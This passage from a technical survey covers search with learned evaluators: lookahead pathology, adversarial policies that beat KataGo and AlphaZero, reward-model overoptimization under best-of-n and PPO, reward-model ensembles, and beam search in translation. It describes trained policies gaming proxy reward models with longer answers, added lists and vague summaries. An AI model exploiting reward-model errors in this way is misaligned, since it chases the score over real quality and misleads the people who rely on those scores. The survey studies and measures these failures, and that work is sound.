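- Practical evaluators give many different scores. Minimax discards extreme values at each layer, as Luštrek (2008), in *Pathology in heuristic search*, explains, so an evaluator with few distinct scores soon has only two left. More options per move speed this up.

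In *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010), Nau, Luštrek and colleagues tried to reconcile these accounts. They concluded that pathology is worst when there are many options per move, little similarity between nearby positions and few distinct scores. Pathology was not widespread in real games, though they found it in some parts of chess and in variants of the board game kalah.

The rule for combining scores also affects whether deeper search helps. Nau tested Pearl's suggestion to treat each score as a probability of winning and multiply probabilities up the tree instead of taking maxima and minima. In P-games with two options per move and 13 moves left, searching to depth 9 instead of depth 1 lowered minimax's accuracy from 0.616 to 0.570 but raised the product rule's from 0.620 to 0.637. The product rule still never won more than 55% of its games against minimax, because slightly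 better decisions at some points in a game often don't change who wins.

### Averaging in Monte Carlo tree search

The tree search in AlphaGo and its successors, known as Monte Carlo tree search, averages evaluations instead of taking maxima and minima. At each position $s$, AlphaZero's simulations follow the move $a$ with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)},$$

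where $Q$ is the average evaluation so far, from the point of view of the player to move, $P$ is the policy network's probability for the move, $N$ counts visits, and $c$ sets how much the search explores.

A single overrated position does less damage when the search averages evaluations than it does under minimax, since one bad evaluation among 100 visits moves the average by only a hundredth of the error. The position's high score also leads the search to run more simulations through it, and these evaluate the positions that follow. If the network scores a lost position as 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, then correctly scores the next ten positions along that line as 0, the average drops to 0.09. The preference for high scores thus directs computation to the positions that most need checking. But if the network also overrates everything that follows, the average stays too high despite the extra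 visits.

Averaging can also overrate a move that has one strong reply. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, compares a chess move that wins a pawn whatever the opponent does with one that wins a rook against almost every reply but loses the queen to one. Minimax chooses the pawn move. With the usual piece values (pawn 1, rook 5, queen 9) and 30 replies, an even average is about +4.5 for the rook move and +1 for the pawn move. Tree search corrects this once it concentrates its visits on the reply that wins the queen, but that can take a long time if the policy network gives the reply a very low probability.

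*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) showed that averaging can produce pathology even when every evaluation is correct. In the paper's artificial games, a player in a winning position always has at least one move that keeps the win, and each other move loses it with probability $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 1$ with two options per move, the player to move is winning in about two thirds of positions far down the tree, whether the first move was right or wrong. A search that spreads its visits evenly therefore gets almost the same average for both moves, while minimax would choose correctly from the same evaluations.

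Their theorem applies only when the exploration constant is extremely high, at least $\sqrt{N^3/(2\ln N)}$ for $N$ simulations. For 100 simulations that is about 330, while evaluations range only from 0 to 1. But in experiments they found the same effect at much lower constants. They drew imperfect evaluations from the distribution of Stockfish's scores and ran up to 100,000 simulations per decision. At $\gamma = 1$, more search led to worse decisions for every exploration constant they tried. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this happened mainly with many options per move and heavy exploration, and at $\gamma = 0.5$ the effect almost disappeared.

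Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated that 40–50% of the chess positions they sampled had a $\gamma$ above 0.9. Chess programs may still avoid the pathology, because neighbouring positions in real games resemble each other, which protects against it. The artificial games lack this resemblance because they keep $\gamma$ fixed throughout and draw each evaluation separately. Nguyen and Ramanujan left open whether the pathology occurs outside artificial games.

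### Why exact rules let search correct errors

When the rules are known exactly, more search usually corrects a value network's errors. Every line in the tree could actually be played, and any line that reaches the end of the game returns the true result. Searching past a misjudged position brings in evaluations closer to the end, where the outcome tends to be clearer. Searching the opponent's replies also reveals moves that the network rated highly only because its evaluation didn't account for a reply. With unlimited search, the program would play perfectly however bad its network was. A robot planner that uses a learned reward or dynamics has no such guarantee, and neither does a search over reasoning steps with a learned verifier.

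Even a little search can make a network much harder to exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. When KataGo played black without search, a simple scripted strategy that played around the edge of the board won 45% of its games. None of their scripted strategies worked well once KataGo used four or more visits per move.

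Search corrects the program's moves but leaves the errors in the network. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero on noughts and crosses, where they could check every legal position. It learned to play optimally, but its value network confidently predicted the wrong winner in about 4% of positions. The errors were largest in positions it had rarely or never visited in training. In some positions, the policy network picked a winning move while the value network predicted defeat. AlphaZero's training penalizes errors in the two outputs separately and doesn't require them to agree.

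To find such errors in larger games, the team had AlphaZero play the move its own search rated worst. Across 100,000 games of Connect Four, this produced more than 50,000 different late positions with large value errors. Normal play rarely reaches these positions, which helps explain how such a strong program can still misjudge them.

The evidence that policy and value disagree is weaker than the evidence of value errors. Grupen and colleagues turned the values of the possible next positions into move probabilities with a softmax and measured their KL divergence from the search's move probabilities. Because values lie between −1 and 1, the softmax can't favour any move strongly. With one winning move and four losing ones, even perfect values give the winning move a probability of only 0.65, so a search that always plays it gets a divergence of 0.43 nats. This may be why a version of AlphaZero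 trained from random positions had nearly perfect values but still scored badly on this measure.

### Errors that survive the search

A program's own search can choose a bad move because the network overrates it, as happens in P-games. An opponent can also steer the game into positions that the network misjudges. In that case the opponent, or the training that produced the opponent, selects for the network's errors, and the program's search may be reducing the damage.

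Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, changed the board directly. They took positions from 19 of AlphaGo Zero's games against itself and added one or two stones that made no difference to the best move or the likely winner. A stronger version of KataGo, running 800 simulations, checked this. They counted an attack on a game as successful if they found at least one altered position where the target version of KataGo switched from a good move to a losing one:

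| Simulations per move | One stone | One or two stones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

The abstract gives 58% for losing moves at 50 simulations, but the detailed results give that figure for a test of KataGo's win estimates. In one example, KataGo missed a move that would have captured a group of stones, because its policy network gave the move such a low probability that 50 simulations didn't explore it properly. Five simulations did slightly worse than none, which could mean that a very small search follows the network's errors without correcting them, although the difference is only three games. Fifty simulations helped a great deal, and the remaining mistakes were subtler. Amateur players recognized all of the sampled blunders made by networks alone, but only 70% of those made with search.

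In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit their own version of AlphaZero. In Go, two passes in a row end the game. The opponent waited until the board was almost full, and then both players passed. AlphaZero lost, even though its value network had given passing a value of 1.0, a certain win. The policy network gave passing such a low probability that it didn't enter the search tree until the very end, which left few simulations to correct the estimate. In one case the search lowered the value to 0.23, but the search had already visited that move so many times that AlphaZero passed anyway.

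This exploit depends on a scoring rule used in most computer Go environments, which leaves dead stones on the board. Human players would have removed the opponent's dead stones before counting and given AlphaZero the win. With more simulations, AlphaZero took much longer to exploit, but the opponent always succeeded eventually. In chess, the same method beat an early version of AlphaZero but failed against versions with at least twice as much training. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the opponent never won a game against those versions and so had nothing to learn from.

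### The cyclic attack on KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Their first adversary won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, so they changed KataGo to prevent this and trained another. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it, so the attack doesn't depend on a quirk of scoring. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before the capture. The adversary loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers learned its method from its games and used it to beat KataGo without computer help.

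KataGo's developer later added positions from such attacks to its training. In response, Wang and colleagues retrained the adversary, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues later did the same in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes another measurement, for the December 2023 version at 65,536 visits.

| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Cyclic adversary's win rate |
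|---|---|---|
| 2022, before defensive training | no search | 100% |
| | 4,096 | 97% |
| | 1 million | 82% |
| | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

Within each version, KataGo was easiest to beat when the network played without search, and more search made it harder to beat. The results at 1 million and 10 million visits come from only 50 games each. But search was far too slow to be a remedy, because 10 million visits take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

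The adversary's falling win rates don't prove that KataGo's judgement improved, since more search also makes KataGo less predictable to the adversary, or might lead it to build fewer rings. Wang and colleagues therefore took ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight. But in five positions from games it had lost with 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move after 1 billion visits.

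The network's errors are probably so persistent because similar positions share them. If it overrates nearly every position that contains the doomed ring, averaging more of these positions doesn't help, and the opponent's best replies look harmless too. A move that saves the ring then seems to gain nothing, because the network already evaluates the position as if the ring were safe. The search reveals the problem only along lines that reach the capture or come close to it. The adversary seems to have learned to delay the capture when it trained against stronger search. In games against KataGo with 1,600 visits, the capture came on average 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 8.4 moves with 10 million visits.

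Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. KataGo's own defensive training stopped the original adversary but failed against retrained ones. One of these won 91% of its games at 512 visits with a different trick that made KataGo needlessly give away two stones, but that worked less well against deeper search. The team then alternated between training KataGo and training the adversary for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat nearly all the earlier adversaries, yet the last adversary still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits. A separately trained adversary won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so combining this defence with search did stop some new attacks.

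For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board step by step, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn to judge a group's safety locally, and that this method fails on large rings. At 65,536 visits, the transformer program still lost 78% of its games to an adversary trained against it, so convolution can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions that would reveal the error. Training against a known attack takes relatively little computation, but there are many variants to find. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend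 against them.

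## Best-of-n and reinforcement learning against the same reward model

A search over chat answers has no game rules to correct the reward model when it overrates one. To compare how much best-of-n and reinforcement learning exploit the reward model's errors, researchers have to track the true score as each method optimizes harder. That score depends on human judgements, and plotting a full set of curves of true score against optimization would require a very large number of them, which would be expensive.

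In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of humans. Most later measurements build on their set-up.

### A reward model in place of people

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained language models to follow instructions. The team took pairs of answers to the same prompt and marked whichever one the gold model scored higher as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons without label noise. They kept 10% for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. (Two even smaller ones did hardly better than chance, and the team left them out.)

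Both methods started from the same reference policy, a language model with 1.2 billion parameters already trained on human demonstrations. The team used best-of-n for the runtime search, at first with up to 1,000 answers per prompt and later with up to 60,000. They trained the amortized policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples answers, scores them, and adjusts the model in small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely. The main PPO runs had no KL penalty. The team shifted all scores so that the reference policy averaged zero.

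With both methods, the average gold score rose and then fell while the average proxy score kept rising. Individual prompts followed this pattern much less closely. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest among ten answers, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 answers, it scored one about a tornado highest, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it scored one about potholes highest, and that answer had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge answer's.

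The gold model makes mistakes too. The experiment measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model, so it can't detect errors that the two share. Gao, Schulman and Hilton list this as the main limitation of their work.

### How far best-of-n moves from the reference policy

To put both methods on one scale, the team measured the KL divergence from the reference policy. For PPO they had to estimate it from samples, but for best-of-n there is a formula. Let $u$ again be an answer's rank by proxy score within the reference policy's output. A random answer's rank is spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the winner's has density $n u^{n-1}$. The winner's density is therefore also the ratio between the two distributions, and the KL divergence is the average of its logarithm over winners:

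$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln u \, du.$$

The last integral equals $-1/n$, which gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

| Candidates $n$ | KL (nats) | $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 |

The reward model appears nowhere in the formula. Best-of-1,000 moves 5.9 nats from the reference policy whether the evaluator is excellent or worthless.

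Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. The derivation assumes that the same answer almost never appears twice. If a model has just two possible answers, each with probability one half, best-of-n can at most make it always give the better one, so the divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. If no answer has a probability above $\delta$, the formula is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. This error is usually negligible for long free-form answers but can be large for prompts with a short obvious answer.

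Beirami and colleagues also showed that the winner of best-of-n beats a fresh answer from the reference policy at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time when the same reward model judges the comparison. Ten candidates are enough for a win rate of about 91%, with a divergence of only 1.4 nats from the reference policy. This helps explain the good reputation of best-of-n in studies that plot win rate against divergence, though a win rate judged by the same reward model can't reveal overoptimization.

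### The two laws

With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that these formulas fitted the gold score $R$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d).$$

They fitted $a$ and $b$ separately for each method. Setting the derivative of the gold score to zero gives each peak. For best-of-n, $a - 2bd = 0$, so the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ with a value of $a^2/4b$. (An appendix to the paper labels $a/2b$ as the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, $a - b\ln d - b = 0$, so the gold score peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ with a value of $b\,e^{a/b-1}$.

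Best-of-n loses all its gains at twice the value of $d$ at its peak, which is four times the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning loses all its gains at $e$ times the value of $d$ at its peak, or about 7.4 times the divergence. In practice, only reinforcement learning is likely to reach that point. If best-of-n peaks at 1,000 candidates, reaching four times the divergence would take about 50 billion candidates, assuming the law still holds at that divergence.

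The square root is there because the highest proxy score should rise almost linearly with $d$. If proxy scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of $n$ lies roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ standard deviations above the average, which is close to $\sqrt 2\, d$. The measured proxy scores rose approximately linearly for both methods, although the team couldn't find a formula that predicted them well.

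With independent Gaussian errors, the true score would also rise in a straight line and $b$ would be zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore attribute the difference between the proxy score's slope and $a$ to regressional Goodhart (selection for noise), and $b$ mostly to extremal Goodhart (answers unlike the reward model's training data). This interpretation applies more loosely to reinforcement learning, because the formula there has an infinite slope at $d = 0$ and can't be right at that point. In that formula, $a$ is the gold score at a divergence of one nat.

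The team chose the law for best-of-n using results for up to 1,000 candidates, before running the search with 60,000. The law predicted the gold score well in that larger search. $d$ grows by only 30% between 1,000 and 60,000 candidates, so the extrapolation is smaller than the candidate counts suggest.

The form of the law for reinforcement learning is less certain. The team that proposed it also tried replacing $\ln d$ with $\ln(1+d)$, which removes the infinite slope but extrapolated substantially worse, and power laws, which need an extra parameter. In 2024, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested the law in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They used policies of three sizes, trained with direct preference optimization and two related methods, which learn from preference comparisons without a separate reward model. The true score was the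 win rate as judged by GPT-4. Quality again rose and then fell as the divergence grew, and many runs with a loose limit on divergence peaked after a quarter of the training data. The reinforcement learning law had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic in $d$, which is the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning law, so the difference between $d$ and $\ln d$ in the two laws is probably not fundamental.

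### What changes the curves

Under both methods, $b$ decreased roughly logarithmically as the proxy reward model grew. For reinforcement learning, $a$ was nearly the same for every proxy size. With $a$ fixed, a smaller $b$ moves the peak to a larger KL divergence and, as long as the peak lies beyond one nat, makes it higher.

Training on more comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size stayed close to chance. Four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times did not improve it.

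Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion. The larger policy started from better answers and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. They had thought that a more capable policy might find the reward model's errors faster. A comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence about much larger policies.

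They also used the law to estimate the benefit of repeatedly training a new reward model on fresh human comparisons. Suppose training covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, each with a new reward model, and that $a$ and $b$ stay the same and distances add up. The total gain is then

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b \ln \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\ln d + b \ln k).$$

The gold score is $b\,d \ln k$ higher than with a single reward model. Taken literally, the formula also puts the peak at $k$ times the distance and makes it $k$ times as high. This can't hold as $k$ keeps growing, so the team expects the formula to fail once the stages become too short.

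### Comparing the methods at equal divergence

Best-of-n raises the gold score at a lower KL divergence than PPO does, and it also starts to overoptimize at a lower divergence. But KL divergence does not measure how hard a method optimizes, so this comparison does not show that runtime search exploits the reward model more.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton reject that conclusion because the two methods diverge from the reference policy in different ways. Best-of-n stays close to it, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Each PPO step starts from the policy the previous step produced, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Much of that divergence may be unrelated to reward.

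Suppose training makes a model end every answer with a harmless phrase that the reference policy used once in a million answers. That alone adds $\ln 10^6$, or 13.8 nats, to the divergence, which is more than that of best-of-60,000, and it needn't change either score. Conversely, a policy can shift a little probability onto extreme answers while barely increasing the divergence, as the construction by Kwa and colleagues illustrates.

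The KL divergence also depends on the direction in which it is measured. The usual direction averages over the new policy's outputs. Averaging over the reference policy's outputs instead gives best-of-n a divergence of up to $n - 1 - \ln n$, according to *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024). For 1,000 candidates, that is up to 992 nats instead of 5.9, because best-of-n almost never returns the low-scoring answers that make up most of the reference policy's output.

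It is also doubtful that PPO's slow start at equal divergence is a property of amortized policies in general. For any limit on divergence, the policy with the highest expected proxy score has the form

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the policy favours high scores. With normally distributed proxy scores, this ideal policy gains $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ standard deviations. At 5.9 nats that is 3.44, while best-of-1,000 gains 3.24. Best-of-n is thus already close to the best possible proxy score for its divergence, and PPO falls short of an optimum that, in principle, a trained policy could reach.

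The main PPO runs had no KL penalty, so the policy had no incentive to limit its divergence. When the team added a penalty, the policy achieved a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but its gold score at that divergence didn't measurably improve, so the extra proxy score was all error. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping the training early, although the team warns that this result may be sensitive to the settings.

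### Comparing them at equal proxy score

Both methods optimize the proxy score, so it is a more natural measure of how much optimization each has done. When Gao, Schulman and Hilton plotted gold score against proxy score, the curves for best-of-n and PPO looked much more alike. At first, PPO needed a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but it later overtook best-of-n and peaked at a higher gold score.

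For a small improvement, more of the apparent gain was error with PPO than with best-of-n. But a developer who could stop each method at its best point would have got better answers from PPO. The team doesn't explain why PPO peaks higher. One possible reason is that PPO can learn to write good answers that the reference policy would almost never produce, so best-of-n would rarely have them to choose from.

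Best-of-n and PPO can also make different kinds of errors at the same proxy score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) includes sample answers from both methods after heavy optimization. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the best-of-n system named the right one in a short answer, then added a puzzling remark about a direct flight from San Francisco. The PPO policy wrote a long paragraph that repeatedly described the airport as a major hub. Coste and colleagues think the reward model had learned to reward length regardless of content. PPO can make every answer longer, while best-of-n can choose only among lengths that the reference policy produces.

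### How far each method goes in practice

A third comparison is between the methods as developers actually run them, where reinforcement learning moves much further from the reference policy than best-of-n does. Best-of-n needs about $e^{K+1}$ candidates to reach a divergence of $K$ nats, so each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as many. Coste and colleagues stopped at 12,500 candidates per prompt, or 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring that many for 1,000 prompts took them about 700 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Reaching 20 nats would take more than a billion candidates per prompt. PPO does its optimization once, during training, and can keep increasing the divergence as training continues.

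*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested best-of-n and reinforcement learning on human preference data for summaries and for a helpful assistant. Best-of-n used at most 64 candidates, which corresponds to a divergence of about 3.2 nats. For reinforcement learning, the team trained a separate policy almost to convergence at each of several penalty strengths. These policies reached much higher divergences, and at the high end their scores from a larger reward model fell even as the training objective improved. This overoptimization was even greater when the judge was a language model that had never seen the preference data. In this experiment, the clear overoptimization occurred in the reinforcement learning policies, which consult no evaluator when they run.

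Coste and colleagues saw something similar when they repeated the earlier experiments with open models, using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Their PPO runs clearly overoptimized. With best-of-n, the effect was hard to see even at 12,500 candidates until they flipped 25% of the labels in the proxy's training data, which is about how often human annotators disagree.

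Their published curves show PPO at divergences of up to 150, but these values aren't comparable with those for best-of-n. They estimated PPO's divergence as the average of $\tfrac12 L^2$, where $L$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two policies assign to an answer. This estimate is accurate when the policies are close but too high when they are far apart. If the formula applies to whole answers, as the paper writes it, an estimate of 150 corresponds to a true divergence of at most $\sqrt{300}$, or about 17 nats. Best-of-n would still need some 90 million candidates to reach that bound.

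### Reward-model ensembles under both methods

If different reward models make different mistakes, a system that uses several should be harder to exploit. Coste and colleagues trained five proxy reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

Under best-of-n, taking the lowest score in an ensemble of reward models, or subtracting the variance from the mean score, eliminated overoptimization for up to 12,500 candidates. The plain mean still overoptimized when the training labels were noisy, because one member that greatly overrates an answer can pull up the average. With noisy labels, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single reward model.

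In PPO without a KL penalty, the same conservative ensembles reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably. The ensembles prevented overoptimization in best-of-n with 12,500 candidates but not in 3,000 steps of PPO without a penalty. This fits the view that reinforcement learning, as researchers usually run it, optimizes harder against the reward model than best-of-n does.

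Eisenstein and colleagues were less hopeful about ensembles. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models by fine-tuning each of five separately pretrained models five times. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but two models from different pretraining runs disagreed about which of 16 answers was best more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining run overrated the answers the others chose, so an ensemble needs separately pretrained members to be really diverse. The five proxy reward models that Coste and colleagues used all came from the same pretraining run.

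On the summary task, best-of-n with a single proxy reward model of the largest size beat the reference policy 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. An ensemble of proxies that shared pretraining raised the win rate to 87.3%, and an ensemble of separately pretrained proxies raised it to 90%. In reinforcement learning, policies trained against separately pretrained ensembles overoptimized in only a few cases, all of them with the smallest reward models.

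But all the members shared some errors, and reinforcement learning exploited them. In the assistant's preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained lists. After training against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers contained them. Summarization policies trained for general quality wrote summaries that were twice as long and copied more from the source. Those trained for factual accuracy wrote short summaries that left out numbers, since a vague summary contains little that could be wrong. An ensemble indicates uncertainty only when its members disagree, and far from the training data they can all be wrong in the same way.

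*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes an ensemble that uses fewer computing resources because its three scoring heads share one network. With a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, PPO against a single reward model again made the gold score rise and then fall. The three-headed model reduced the fall.

### How much optimization a preference dataset supports

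None of these experiments gives a rule for how far to optimize with a given amount of preference data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton varied the amount but found no clean relationship. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) proposes that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\ln M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the limit on KL divergence.

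They derive it from a simple model. Each possible response has a true value drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of all responses relevant. A policy learns about the values only through comparisons of $M$ pairs that were chosen in advance. Its gain over the reference policy is then at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

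The limit involving $K$ holds even for a policy that knows every true value, because it can't favour the best responses more strongly than its divergence allows. The limit involving $M$ arises because the policy has information only about responses that appear in the comparisons. There are at most $2M$ of these, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt, so the policy can't do better on average than a perfect judge choosing among about $2pM$ responses. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset that nearly reaches the limit. It compares all pairs among $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, and the gain falls short of the limit by a factor of at most about $\sqrt 2$ for large $M$ and $K$. The result also holds when the labels are noisy.

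For best-of-n, this means the useful number of candidates grows at most in proportion to the number of comparisons. Adding data also brings little improvement, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40%. Nobody knows $p$ for a real set of prompts, so we can use the rule to predict how the limit should grow but not to calculate its value.

The team tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chats, sampled 600 answers to each from a 4-billion-parameter language model, and paired the answers to get 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained ten proxies of each kind on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, ran best-of-n with every proxy, and recorded the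 highest gold score at any $n$.

For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for a straight line in $\ln M$, 80.3% for one in $\sqrt M$, and 57.1% for one in $M$. The data rule out fast growth but barely distinguish $\sqrt{\ln M}$ from $\ln M$ at this size. For the larger proxies with clean labels, the difference between these two fits was statistically significant. With noisy labels, which flipped about a third of the comparisons, the fits were somewhat worse, and for the smallest proxy $\ln M$ fit marginally better than $\sqrt{\ln M}$.

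The team added comparisons by adding prompts, so the growth may come partly from the wider range of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. A proxy trained on two prompts may do badly because it has seen so few topics, however many comparisons it was trained on. The team also fitted only the peaks, so the experiment didn't test how $M$ and $K$ interact.

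The theory also doesn't account for the fall after the peak. It uses an evaluator that scores each response at its expected true score given the data, so the expected true score of whatever a policy picks equals the expected proxy score. Optimizing harder against such an evaluator eventually stops helping, but it never lowers the expected true score. Real reward models aren't this well calibrated on the answers they score highest.

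Aouad and colleagues repeated the test with an idealized form of reinforcement learning. They reweighted the 8,192 sampled answers in proportion to $e^{\hat r/\lambda}$, which approximates the optimal policy for a reward with a KL penalty. The fits were almost the same as for best-of-n, with 99.1% of the variance explained for the smallest proxy. This agrees with the calculation that best-of-n is close to the ideal policy at equal divergence. But reweighting trains no policy, and it is limited to answers in the sample and to a divergence of at most $\ln 8{,}192$, about 9 nats, from the reference policy. It therefore doesn't reproduce the long drift from the reference policy that distinguished PPO from best-of-n in the earlier experiments.

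## Language-model search guided by learned verifiers

Best-of-n compares answers only once they are finished. A system can also score partial answers as the model writes them and continue only those that look promising. Machine translation systems have long done this, using the probability the model assigns to the text as their evaluator.

### Wider beams in machine translation

A neural translation model writes one word at a time and gives each possible next word a probability. The score of a translation $y$ of a sentence $x$ is the sum of the logarithms:

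$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_j \log P(y_j \mid y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}, x).$$

*Beam search* looks for a high-scoring translation by repeatedly extending partial translations with every possible next word and keeping a fixed number of the highest-scoring results (the beam size). In older statistical systems, larger beams usually gave better translations. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested neural systems on eight language pairs and found that quality almost always fell beyond some beam size, from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian, mainly because larger beams produced shorter translations.

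Very large beams reduce translation quality much more. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports that increasing the beam from 10 to 1,000 lowered a Russian–English system's score by more than 20 points on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations. With the larger beam, 37.3% of the translations were empty.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the most probable translation of every sentence in an English–German test set. Each added word lowers a translation's probability, so their search could safely drop any partial translation already less probable than the best complete one found so far.

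| Search | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam of 1 | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

An empty translation can be more probable than a good one because each added word lowers a translation's probability. If the model gives each word of a good 30-word translation a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of $0.7^{30}$, or about 1 in 44,000. If the model also gives ending the sentence immediately a probability of 1 in 10,000, the empty translation is more probable. A good 10-word translation, with a probability of about 1 in 35, is still far more probable than the empty one. The problem also grew with length in the English–German test, where the most probable translation was empty for almost all sentences of more than 40 tokens (words or pieces of words).

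In this example, sampling from the model would return an empty translation only once in 10,000 attempts, while an exact search would return it every time. The same network can therefore work well as a policy to sample from and very badly as an objective to maximize. However, this is an extreme case of a poor evaluator, because the network was trained to predict the next word, not to rank whole translations by quality.

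Most of the damage came from the bias towards short translations, which is fairly easy to correct. When Stahlberg and Byrne divided each score by the translation's length, exact search rose from 27.2 to 36.4 BLEU on about half of the test set. Ordinary beam search with a beam size of 10 scored 37.0 on the same sentences. In the Russian–English system, adding a tuned reward for each word recovered 22 points at a beam size of 1,000.

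### Ranking finished solutions

When Cobbe and colleagues used a separate verifier to rank solutions to GSM8K, their collection of arithmetic problems, accuracy declined only beyond about 400 solutions per problem, and much less than in translation. Letting several top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer improved results. Voting worked best with the top 3 to 5 solutions out of 100, and with about the top 30 out of 3,200. It probably helps because a wrong answer that the verifier ranks highly is then chosen only if other highly ranked solutions reach it too.

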